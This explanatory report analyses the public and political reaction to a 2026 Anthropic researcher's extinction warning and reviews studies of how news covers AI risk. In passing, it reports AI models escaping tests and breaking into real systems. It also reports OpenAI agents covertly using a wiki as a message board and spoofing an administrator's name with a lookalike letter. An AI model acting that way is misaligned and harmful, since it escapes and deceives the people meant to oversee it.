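President Trump disagreed with the warnings, more strongly each time. On Thursday 10 September, a reporter asked whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). His concern was losing to China. On Sunday, he conceded that "we can put guardrails", but blamed "negative forces" for raising fears of things he said would not happen. Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026) reported that by Monday he was calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and writing of a "SICK conspiracy" against the technology. He also accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel".

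Other Republicans did not go as far as the president. In ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson asked for "some guardrails, some safety measures" and proposed one big meeting with industry leaders, but insisted that nobody needed to panic. David Sacks, chair of the president's council of science advisers, instead demanded that Anthropic's share sale wait until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. Former president Barack Obama told Democrats to campaign on AI safety, though he spoke mainly about children and jobs.

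The alarm spread abroad within the week, but it was not always about extinction. A former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, and the United Nations Security Council planned a meeting on AI. That weekend, China's spy chief, Chen Yixin, warned that foreign powers could use American models to hack Chinese infrastructure and disturb social order.

### What a view count shows

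The earlier resignations of Leike and Sharma are a useful comparison because, like Coxon, each left a leading lab over safety and announced it on X. The figures for Leike and Sharma come from Lichtenberg, and those for Coxon come from Axios.

| Researcher | Company | Date | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
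| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 110 million by 9 September, 142 million a day later |

Coxon's post had about 23 times as many views as Leike's and about 140 times as many as Sharma's. X counted the views for all three, so quirks in how it counts are unlikely to explain gaps that large.

The number of people who saw the posts is much less certain, because a view is counted each time a post appears on a screen and the same person can see it more than once. If each person accounted for four views on average, 142 million views would mean about 35 million people, spread over many countries. In *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, an Associated Press report, Huamani (2026) treats views as people and says that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Lichtenberg makes a similar mistake by referring to over 100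 million accounts.

A view also doesn't show that anyone read the post or believed it. Some users probably saw it only because someone they followed was making fun of it. Views don't measure opinion, so they don't support Lichtenberg's claim that "the wisdom of crowds is speaking loudly". Polls taken later that month are a better guide to what people believed.

If the post had passed 100 million views overnight, most of its views came before Wednesday's television interviews, so the interviews cannot explain its initial spread. Television covered the story because the post had already been so widely viewed, and that coverage reached people who do not use X.

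### Why this warning and not the earlier ones

Anyone could understand Coxon's claim that the people building AI thought it might kill everyone by 2030. Leike wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", which sounds like a complaint about management. Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril", but was less blunt about who would die and when. Lichtenberg counts at least five notable resignations or joint statements over safety since 2023, including Coxon's, and finds little difference in the argument. He calls Leike's post "nearly identical", though the wording was quite different.

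Plain wording alone was not enough to reach a mass audience. Eliezer Yudkowsky had been at least as blunt in TIME in 2023, and reporters at the White House chuckled. Coxon's post also lacked detail. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" because he offered no documents or specific instances of negligence. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, since everything he had said was already public. The lack of detail may even have helped the post spread, because the companies had no specific allegation to deny.

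Support from current staff probably mattered more. People can dismiss someone who has just quit as disgruntled or as a junior employee who misunderstood, but they could not easily dismiss Hubinger, whose job was to work on the problem he said Anthropic had no plan to solve. Axios said his reply made the warning "vastly more explosive". Support then came from Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who was joining the board of its nonprofit foundation. He had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and to be made safe, but now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction was a not unreasonable estimate.

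A good objection to this explanation is that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a statement about extinction in May 2023, and the public reaction was much smaller. But that statement was a careful sentence about a global priority. In September 2026, people at one company gave a number and a date, and admitted that they did not know how to prevent the outcome. Even so, Coxon's post was already spreading fast when Hubinger replied, so some of the attention Hubinger received came from the post's success.

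Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI models had escaped from tests and broken into real computer systems, which gave people concrete examples of AI going wrong. These incidents cannot fully explain the warnings' reach either, because the employees' letter came out a week after OpenAI's disclosure and did not attract comparable attention.

### A public that was already angry

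Many Americans disliked the AI industry before they heard warnings about extinction. Their main complaint was about data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. These use a lot of electricity, and people worried about their power bills, water and farmland. Lichtenberg cites three sets of polls, by Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup, that all show opinion shifting in February and March 2026, from a roughly even three-way split to majority opposition.

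By September, opposition to data centres was broad. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about higher electricity rates. Gallup and The Economist/YouGov both found at least 71% against a data centre in their own area, which made data centres less popular than nuclear plants. Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict new projects.

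People who already think that AI companies are raising household bills and threatening jobs have less reason to trust those companies on safety. They may also share a warning because it embarrasses the companies, without thinking much about superintelligence. This could explain why Leike's 2024 warning had little effect, since few people then had any opinion about data centres.

Sharma's resignation came in February 2026, just as opinion was turning, so it neither confirms nor refutes the explanation. The employees' letter came in July, well after opinion had turned. If public anger were enough to make a warning spread, the letter should have reached many more people than it did. But the letter was also cautious, so the comparison is not entirely fair.

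Anger over data centres explains the politicians' response better than it explains the 142 million views. Users of X in London or Mumbai had no stake in Pennsylvania's power bills. But members of Congress were two months from an election in which AI was already an issue, and they risked little by siding with a whistleblower against unpopular companies. Axios reported that the labs most feared both parties rushing to slow or stop AI before the vote.

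### How an availability cascade works

Once the post had taken off, its popularity may have helped it spread further. Lichtenberg raises the possibility of an availability cascade, an idea from the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. A cascade begins when a claim gets noticed, perhaps by luck. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind, so a claim they have just heard several times seems more plausible. Some repeat it because they now believe it, or because they would look careless if they ignored what everyone was discussing. Journalists then report that everyone is discussing it, so more people hear the claim, hear it more often, and repeat it in turn.

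Copying other people's opinions can be reasonable for each person who does it. Suppose people start out undecided about a claim, each has a private hunch that is right two times out of three, and they announce their opinions one after another. The first two say the claim is true. The third person's hunch is that the claim is false, but that hunch is outnumbered two to one, so the third person sensibly agrees with the others. The fourth hears three people in favour, although the third added no information, and agrees too, as does everyone after that. Economists call this an information cascade.

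In this example, the first two people are both right four times in nine and both wrong one time in nine, so when they agree, they are wrong one time in five. If a million people follow them, the chance of error is still one in five, although the claim appears to have overwhelming support.

Neither process depends on whether the claim is true. A correct flood warning and a false rumour about a bank can both spread this way. As Lichtenberg notes, the reach of Coxon's post is therefore not evidence that he was more credible than Sharma or Hinton. Calling the reaction a panic does not refute him either. Whether AI might kill everyone depends on how AI systems behave and what their makers can control, not on how many people are discussing it.

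The idea fits some of what happened. Small differences in the first hours, such as which well-known accounts shared a post, can grow into very large ones, which may partly explain why Coxon had 140 times as many views as Sharma. Denials can also feed a cascade, because they repeat the claim. When Trump dismissed the fear, both Business Standard and Geo News put the word "extinction" in their headlines. But the explanation is hard to test, because it would fit almost any post that went viral.

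It fits the researchers' replies less well. Hubinger and Marks said that Coxon had correctly described what they and their colleagues already believed, not that he had persuaded them. A willingness to state those beliefs to a wide audience seems to have spread among insiders that week.

### What had come of it by December

New events kept the story in the news after the first week. On 17 September Coxon appeared on television again, in PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns what may lie* (2026), after OpenAI announced six more instances of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models. Four days later Trump told Americans that robots would not be attacking them any time soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

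By late autumn, the leading participants argued less about whether AI might kill everyone and more about what rules the companies should follow. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objected to treating the risk as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the size of the risk depended on what developers and governments did. He proposed principles for legislation, which the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) lists as five in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. These essays and the replies to them show that the debate continued, but only a month-by-month count of news stories could show how much of the general public's news it still took up.

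The companies kept one of their September promises fairly quickly. According to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026), in October the company gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Under these agreements, OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

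Congress had passed none of the AI bills before it. In the week of Coxon's post, Representative Lori Trahan had pointed to the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would establish oversight of advanced models. Supporters of a stricter approach backed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced development until safety rules were in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals that were before Congress or in draft on 4 December, not including the ban. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released.

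The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, came closest to what Amodei had asked for, because it would let the government limit how fast AI's capabilities grow. It was still a discussion draft with a single Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Three months is not long for Congress to pass a law on a new subject. Cruz and Johnson had both called for guardrails within a week of Coxon's post, but agreeing on what those guardrails should be had proved much harder.

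## What does news coverage of AI risk say, and who speaks in it?

Extinction was a minor theme in news about AI until at least late 2024. Researchers' counts found far more coverage of jobs, deception, privacy and profits. In the largest recent count of reported harms, about 7% of the articles that mentioned any harm from AI mentioned an existential one. Apart from journalists, people from companies and research spoke most in AI stories. These counts stop nearly two years before Jacob Coxon's resignation, so they don't include coverage of the warnings of September 2026.

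### How researchers count what is in the news

The standard way to quantify news coverage is content analysis. Researchers choose outlets, collect their articles, sort the articles into categories using a written codebook, and check that different people would sort them the same way. Choices at every stage affect the result.

Two studies of AI news coverage sampled entirely different outlets because the researchers were interested in different readers. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examines The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal because prestigious newspapers can influence people in power. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examines 18 of the world's most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the Daily Mail, to find out what the wider public was reading.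 It excludes sites that require a subscription.

Articles about AI are hard to collect because a search for "AI" also returns unrelated ones. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, searched 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East and got 48,201 articles, including some about Air India. They had a language model name the three central topics of each article, and kept the 8,924 articles where AI was one of the three. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, avoided the abbreviation because it also matched journalists' initials, so their search missed any article that never spelled the term out.

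Vicsek and colleagues then had three graduate students record 40 facts about each of 208 articles, such as whether it stressed AI's benefits or its drawbacks and whom it quoted. Zai and colleagues had 11 people read 1,588 articles and note every frame and who was speaking. They found 6,841 frames.

To check the coding, researchers give some articles to more than one coder and measure how often they agree. The raw percentage is misleading when a category is rare. Suppose two coders each mark 10 of 100 articles as mentioning extinction, but have only five of those articles in common. They still agree on 90 articles, the five that both marked and the 85 that neither did. If they had each marked 10 articles at random, they would have agreed on about 82. Researchers therefore report the coders' improvement over chance as a share of the maximum possible improvement, which in this example is (90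 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or 0.44. The exact formulas vary, but 1 always means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The coders for Vicsek and colleagues generally scored above 0.80, and those for Zai and colleagues scored 0.70 on frames, which is acceptable for a judgement of this kind.

Tens of thousands of articles are too many to label by hand, so larger studies use software, now often a language model. The researchers first label a sample themselves and compare the software's labels with their own. Software labels articles consistently and at low cost, but it can repeat the same error across the whole set.

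### Before ChatGPT: a business story with a positive tone

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, summarises a study of 399 American newspaper articles from 2009 to 2018. Most ran in the business and technology sections, and the articles mostly framed AI in terms of productivity and profit. *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2024) examines about a decade of coverage in The New York Times, The Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo. English-language coverage grew more critical in those years, but until ChatGPT's release it still focused more on AI's expected benefits than on its risks.

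Vicsek and colleagues also counted the articles that had AI as a main subject in the three dailies they studied. They found very few from 2010 to 2015, so Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking gave their 2014 warnings when these papers seldom wrote about AI. The number rose from about 2016, peaked in 2019, fell, and then rose sharply in 2023.

For their close reading, Vicsek and colleagues used articles from July 2021 to June 2022, a period that ended five months before ChatGPT came out. Benefits outweighed costs in 46% of the articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37%. The newspapers differed widely. At The Wall Street Journal, 58% of articles focused mainly on benefits and 27% on costs. At The Washington Post, 29% focused mainly on benefits and half on costs. The New York Times was in between. The Journal published nearly half of the articles, so the sample would have looked negative overall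 without it.

The most common complaint that year, raised in 53% of articles, was that AI did not work well enough. About a quarter raised power and regulation, and another quarter raised bias and inequality. Only five of the 208 articles mentioned mass unemployment, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, usually in articles that criticised them as unrealistic. A regular reader of these papers in mid-2022 would have had little reason to think that anyone serious expected AGI soon.

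Ryazanov and colleagues examined how this changed, using 5,846 articles from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch. After the launch, coverage rose tenfold, and sentences about AI more often concerned danger and more often featured experts and political leaders. This fits the events of spring 2023, when the open letter calling for a pause and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google made news. But the sample ends on 31 May 2023, one day after the leaders of the main AI companies signed the statement on extinction, so it contains hardly any coverage of it.

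By 2024, news about AI was more negative in North America than elsewhere, but so was other North American news. Piper and Pearman asked two language models to state the moral of each story in a sentence and to judge whether its tone was negative, neutral or positive. For comparison, they did the same for 4,000 articles from their search that were not mainly about AI. About 33% of North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. Among the North American comparison articles, 41% were negative, so American and Canadian coverage of AI was, if anything, slightly less negative than coverage of other subjects.

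North American stories about AI were also about 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral. This gap shrank to 5 points when Piper and Pearman compared stories of similar tone, so most of the extra caution is associated with a generally negative style of news, and only a small part seems specific to AI.

### Which risks the news reports

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) provides the broadest recent evidence on particular risks. The researchers used GDELT, a project that monitors online news around the world, to find English-language articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024. They removed company blogs and unreliable sites, then lost most of the remaining articles to paywalls and dead links, which left 42,853 articles from 27 countries. The language model GPT-4o identified negative effects of AI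 in 16,312 of them and sorted those effects into categories.

| Category of risk | Examples | Share of articles reporting harm |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, election misinformation, deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Relying too much on AI, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse images, harassment, weapons instructions | 8.3% |
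| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control, misalignment | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Use of energy and water, carbon emissions | 1.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an article can report several risks. The existential share is a percentage of the articles that reported some harm. It comes to about 1,180 articles, less than 3% of all the AI articles collected. The category also includes loss of control that leads to war or cyber conflict, so articles about human extinction must be rarer still.

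The ranking is also approximate. When Allaham and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 1,060 summaries that people had already sorted, it put about 15% of them into a plainly wrong category. They therefore reported only the six categories in which it identified at least 70% of the summaries that human coders had placed there, and left out another six, including technical failures and problems of governance. The gap between 51% and 7% is far too large for these errors to explain, but the true order of existential and content-safety risks could easily be the reverse.

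Such findings can quickly become outdated. Environmental harm, in the bottom row of the table, appeared in fewer than 2% of these articles, yet by 2026 data centres' use of electricity and water had become Americans' main complaint about the AI industry. News about existential risk may have changed as much since October 2024. Counting articles can't determine whether 7% was too much or too little attention, because that depends on how large the danger is.

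In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, the same three researchers (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) looked more closely at fewer countries. They examined 12,385 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa that reported harm. This time they sorted the articles into seven categories from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology catalogue of AI risks, and GPT-4o matched the human coders much better. In the United States, 37% of the articles covered socioeconomic and environmental harm, 31% covered malicious use, and 20% covered the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems.

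The category behind that 20% includes both AI that might wipe out humanity and chatbots whose safeguards are easy to get round, so the figure does not show that existential risk was more prominent than the 27-country study suggests. Although the two studies drew on much the same pool of news, someone could quote the 20% to argue that the press was obsessed with rogue AI, or the 7% to argue the reverse.

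### Left and right

American outlets on the left and the right often reported the same kind of risk but blamed opposite sides for it. Allaham and colleagues sorted the 7,893 American articles in the six-country study using the website Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of outlets' politics. Malicious use appeared in 43% of articles from right-wing outlets and 36% of those from left-wing ones. The typical fear in right-wing outlets was that the government would make AI "woke" or use it to suppress conservative opinion, while in left-wing outlets it was that AI would promote extremist content and false claims of voter fraud. Right-wing outlets also wrote more about discrimination (36% of articles, against 25%), but often meant discrimination against conservatives. They wrote less about socioeconomic and environmental harm (26%, against 37%).

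In the 27-country study, right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles about harm, slightly more than the 6.8% in left-wing outlets. Similarly, in the American articles about AI safety, left-wing outlets tended to write about systems that were unreliable or had weak safeguards, while right-wing outlets tended to write about mass harm, extinction and loss of control over civilisation.

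Most of the American articles came from outlets nearer the centre. Only about 6%, or roughly 460, came from the right-wing group, so a few websites that publish often could have produced much of the pattern. The pattern also predates Donald Trump's return to the presidency and his dismissal of the fear as a hoax, and right-wing outlets may or may not have adopted his view.

### Who gets to speak

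Journalists supply most of the framing in news stories about AI. Zai and colleagues studied coverage from November 2020 to November 2022 in one quality paper and one tabloid each from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. Journalists supplied 63% of the frames in their own voice, people from business 13%, scientists 12%, experts outside science 6% and politicians 3%. Business and science together accounted for about two-thirds of the frames that didn't come from journalists.

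Zai and colleagues also ran software over the same articles, and its results differed greatly from the human count. Politicians led with 33% of voices, and journalists fell to 15%. The software looked for named people who were the subject of a sentence, so it counted a president whom an article merely discussed and missed reporters, who seldom name themselves. The human count is more believable here. A finding that politicians dominate the debate about AI can depend on how the researchers identified speakers.

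An article's tone is related to the kinds of people it quotes. The table shows how Vicsek and colleagues classified articles in the three American dailies, by the kinds of people the articles quoted. An article can appear in several rows.

| Source quoted | Articles | Mainly costs | Mainly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone at a company | 155 | 30% | 51% |
| Expert or researcher outside companies | 134 | 34% | 43% |
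| Former company employee | 32 | 56% | 31% |
| Politician or official | 35 | 63% | 14% |
| Activist | 8 | 88% | 13% |

Three-quarters of the articles quoted someone from a company, and only eight quoted an activist. Tone differed most by whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake, including university researchers describing their own work, 71% were mainly positive, compared with 12% of those that quoted no one with a stake.

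This does not prove that company sources make stories positive, because a story's subject also affects whom reporters quote. They call the company about a product launch and look for critics when investigating a scandal. Reporters can also supply the criticism themselves. Of the New York Times articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% still focused mainly on drawbacks, compared with 7% at The Wall Street Journal.

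The range of experts can be narrow too. Ryazanov and colleagues describe an earlier study of 30 years of American and British coverage, in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space and women made up only 6% of the experts. When so few people speak for a field, one leading figure's change of mind, such as Hinton's in 2023, can noticeably affect what the news reports about expert opinion.

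Predictions of catastrophe were rare, and few came from companies. Zai and colleagues coded 6,841 frames, of which 277, or 4%, presented AI as humanity's downfall or as escaping human control. Nearly three times as many presented it as a wonder that would solve all sorts of problems. Journalists supplied 175 of the 277 apocalyptic frames, and people from business supplied 21. Campaigners, citizens and experts outside science supplied 51, a much larger proportion than they supplied of all frames.

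The events of September 2026 were unusual. Readers were already used to former employees like Coxon criticising the industry, but Evan Hubinger and his colleagues still worked at Anthropic. Earlier stories had usually quoted people in their position explaining what AI could do for customers. Journalists tend to treat it as news when sources speak against their own apparent interest, which probably helped the story get coverage.

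### What a business frame does to the subject

Business coverage of AI continued after the early studies. *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026), which examines English and Spanish news, identifies "technology as business" as one of six main narratives, alongside others such as surveillance and AI versus humans. Journalists using a business frame present AI as a matter of investment, competition and returns, and judge events by their effect on these. Such coverage does not necessarily flatter companies.

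AGI fits this frame easily. Journalists treat a prediction that AGI will arrive in 2028 as a market forecast and ask which companies will gain. They treat work towards AGI as a race in which the main danger is coming second, and a company's claim to be close to AGI as a reason for its valuation. In each case, a journalist can write an accurate and useful article without asking whether anyone should build AGI.

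In the same frame, safety is part of a company's reputation. Being careful may win a company cautious customers, and an alarming disclosure may hurt its share sale. Some people called Hubinger's estimate a blunder and others called it a marketing ploy. They disagreed about whether it would harm or help Anthropic, but they could hold either view without judging whether the estimate was right.

The June 2022 Wall Street Journal article "Tech Giants Pour Billions Into AI, but Hype Doesn't Always Match Reality", which Vicsek and colleagues discuss, is a good example of critical business reporting. The reporters, Karen Hao and Miles Kruppa, quoted researchers who wanted companies to lower expectations, and warned that exaggeration was distorting policymakers' understanding of the technology. The article is sceptical of the companies because AI might do less than investors had paid for. It could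 teach a reader about the industry without helping them understand the fear that AI will cause extinction by doing far more than anyone can control.

A more recent example is the EconoTimes report on Anthropic's registration filing, headlined "Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million". That same year, several of those employees said AI could kill everyone. The headline presents the workforce as a measure of efficiency, which is normal in coverage of a company about to sell shares.

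Extinction is particularly hard to express in financial terms. Investors who foresee a lawsuit, a new law or a failed product can profit when the share price falls, but nobody could collect on a correct bet that everyone will die. Markets therefore have little reason to price the risk, and reporters will find little sign of it in prices.

There is a good case for the business frame, because insiders themselves describe competition and money as central to the danger. They say that a company can't slow down unless its rivals do too. Business reporters are well placed to test that claim by asking who is investing, what investors were promised and what would happen to a company that paused. The frame is a problem mainly when it is the only one readers see.

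### The future as a drama, or as a choice

In the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, João Magalhães and Rik Smit analysed coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil. They found that all three newspapers treated AI as inevitable but its outcome as uncertain, which may explain why the option of not building AGI received little attention. The coverage portrayed governments, companies, experts and citizens as struggling over where the technology would lead, and articles in all three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change.

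Magalhães and Smit call this a "mediated technological drama". They think the phrase describes the coverage better than the common charge that journalists simply hype AI, because the stories contained so much conflict and doubt. But Magalhães faults journalists for presenting AI as inevitable, which in his view served the interests of the big technology companies. He would have given more space to people who called for radical resistance.

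The drama and the business frame fit together well. If someone will certainly build AGI, the sensible questions are who will build it first and how to prepare, and a ban looks naive however large the risk is.

Still, coverage did include the question of pace. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) combined a computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and tweets from 2018 to 2024 with 57 interviews with people who work in AI. They identified three main debates: how people should create AI, whether an AI system is a tool or something like a mind, and how to use the technology, especially whether to speed up or slow down its development. The question of pace was therefore already familiar when Dario Amodei and others put it to Congress in September 2026. Magalhães and Smit's findings suggest, though, that newspapers more often discussed how fast to develop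 the technology than whether to develop it at all.

### What the samples leave out

The newest articles in any of these studies date from 2024, so the studies don't cover the 2025 book and statement on superintelligence, the July 2026 employees' letter or anything that followed Coxon's post. Piper and Pearman expect the tone of AI news to be fairly stable because it follows the general tone of news in each region. They may be right about tone, but the subjects of coverage can change within two years, as the rise of data centres as an issue shows.

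Most of the outlets publish in English, and many are prestigious papers with educated readers. Ryazanov and colleagues note that most of the largest earlier studies relied mainly on The New York Times. Their own sample, and those of Allaham and colleagues, underrepresent paywalled outlets because software cannot easily collect their articles. English-language outlets in China or the Middle East may also differ from the ones most people there read. Studies of news in other languages tend to be small. Ranieri's *Media Coverage of Artificial Intelligence* examined 104 articles in two leading Brazilian newspapers and found the coverage superficial, with little diversity of opinion.

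Nearly all of this research is also based on written articles. A study that counted only newspaper articles from September 2026 would miss much of what people saw that month, because it was on X, television and Instagram.

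## Does the press exaggerate the danger or neglect it?

After Jacob Coxon's resignation, some critics accused journalists of spreading panic, while others thought the press was finally reporting what AI researchers had believed for years. The critics' best points are that reporters seldom asked what the warnings were based on or who was helping to publicise them. The claim that the AI industry made up the danger is much weaker.

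### Taking the industry's word for it

Critics were complaining about credulous AI reporting before the alarm about AI's dangers. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute at Oxford, argued that AI companies tend to lead the coverage and that reporters often take their claims at face value. He cited a British study in which nearly 60% of articles followed an industry product, initiative or announcement. He was thinking mainly of promises, such as the idea that AI could solve almost any problem.

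Ball makes the same complaint about warnings in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He thinks journalists assumed in September 2026 that the people making the technology knew best. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that a 10% risk of extinction was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only reply, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball believes the industry imposed this story by promoting the myth that the men who build AI are so brilliant that nobody else can understand their work.

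He is right that the presenter should have asked a follow-up question. But the industry can't have started the story, because people were arguing about it on mailing lists before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The ideas spread from the forums to the companies. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, by the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying that LessWrong's ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Reporters then face a different problem, because if the heads of rival companies all got the fear from the same place, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached it independently.

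### Fear as marketing

When a company calls its product dangerous, it also implies that the product is powerful. *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026) lists several ways talk of doom could help technology companies. Such talk exaggerates what their software can do, prepares the ground for laws that protect them from competitors, and distances executives from their own bad decisions.

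This explanation doesn't account for the many people giving warnings who have no AI to sell. Yoshua Bengio works at a university, and Hinton left Google before he spoke out. Coxon expected the accusation and wrote in his post, "This is not a marketing stunt", as the newsletter Obsolete reports. Even Gizmodo's unflattering *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* accepts that he would not profit from a higher valuation of Anthropic.

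The suspicion is reasonable for executives, but they may still be right. A roofer who warns that a roof is about to collapse stands to gain from the repair, but the warning may be true, so it is sensible to have someone who isn't selling repairs inspect the roof. For journalists covering AI, that means reporting what outside evaluators find and how much the companies let them see.

### Distraction from present harms

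In *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands*, Zitron (2026) objects that Coxon never mentioned the people AI has already hurt. His examples include a lawsuit over ChatGPT's alleged role as a "suicide coach", a murder-suicide, and pollution from the gas turbines that power a data centre. In an earlier article, *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) complains that the words "corruption" and "deregulation" hardly appeared in the September coverage. He thinks that American regulators no longer function, that this is the deadlier story, and that doomsday coverage lets news organisations chase clicks without challenging anyone powerful.

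Bode weakens his case by attacking the claim that software is about to become conscious. The argument that AI could cause human extinction does not depend on that claim, because an AI system could pursue a harmful aim without being aware of anything. Bode also accepts that criminals could use AI to make biological weapons or take down a power grid, and that automated hacking has become frighteningly fast. His views are therefore closer than his tone suggests to those of Dario Amodei, whose most vivid warning was about hacking.

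Stories about extinction could distract from other harms in two ways. They might make readers care less about those harms, which researchers have tested in an experiment. They might also take up space and reporters' time that would have gone to other harms. This second kind of distraction can't have happened on a large scale before late 2024, when existential risk was still a small part of the coverage, but it could have happened in September 2026. According to Bode, President Trump also deliberately lumped the doomsday talk together with complaints about pollution and jobs, which made it easier to dismiss them all.

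Word choice can also draw attention away from a company's responsibility. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) objects that "rogue" makes for good headlines but obscures important issues. Moody still finds the incidents worrying. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on tasks. They made some edits under an administrator's name with one letter replaced by an identical-looking Cyrillic one. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before disclosing it. A good report would cover both the agents' behaviour and how long the company took to disclose it.

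### Can the companies build superintelligence at all?

If superintelligence can't be built, much of the coverage is about a fantasy. Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build it, or even whether it is possible. If it is, he thinks it is "many, many key technical innovations away", and that making today's language models bigger won't be nearly enough. He says the idea that AI will reach superintelligence by improving itself is a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s.

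One of Newport's readers found this hard to reconcile with the pace of progress. The reader cited ARC-AGI-3, a difficult reasoning test on which the best models had scored no more than 2% early in 2026 but had since made huge gains. Another reader replied that such tests measure knowledge in a contained setting rather than raw intelligence.

Newport may be right that size alone is not enough, but the companies are also relying on AI to help develop its successors, and that is no longer just a trope. By June 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. Even Sharp (2026), who criticizes the September warnings in *Some of All Fears*, is sure that some version of self-improving AI will exist soon, if it doesn't already.

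None of this shows that superintelligence is close, because an AI system can write most of a company's code and still not come up with the innovations Newport thinks are missing. But the phrase "fairy tale" is now too strong, and would be a poor reason for an editor to drop the subject.

Newport doesn't want editors to drop the subject either. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" and thinks the pursuit of superintelligence makes companies reckless. He compares OpenAI's tests before the Hugging Face break-in to putting experimental self-driving cars on a motorway and hoping one avoids crashing long enough to win a navigation contest.

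### The case for covering it

A danger can be news even if it is unlikely. Editors report a hurricane that has a one in ten chance of hitting a city because residents need to know before it arrives. When many experts take a threat to everyone's life seriously, readers have a similar interest in knowing about it, and in knowing that other experts disagree.

Journalists who cover AI have also defended critical coverage as a way to hold companies to account. "There's no accountability in congratulating a company for achieving great AI," Ryan Heath, then at Axios, told Weiss-Blatt. Karen Hao, then at The Wall Street Journal, told her that the long-term worries were based on real short-term problems, which would get worse if nobody dealt with them. If Hao is right, reporters don't have to choose between covering present harms and future ones.

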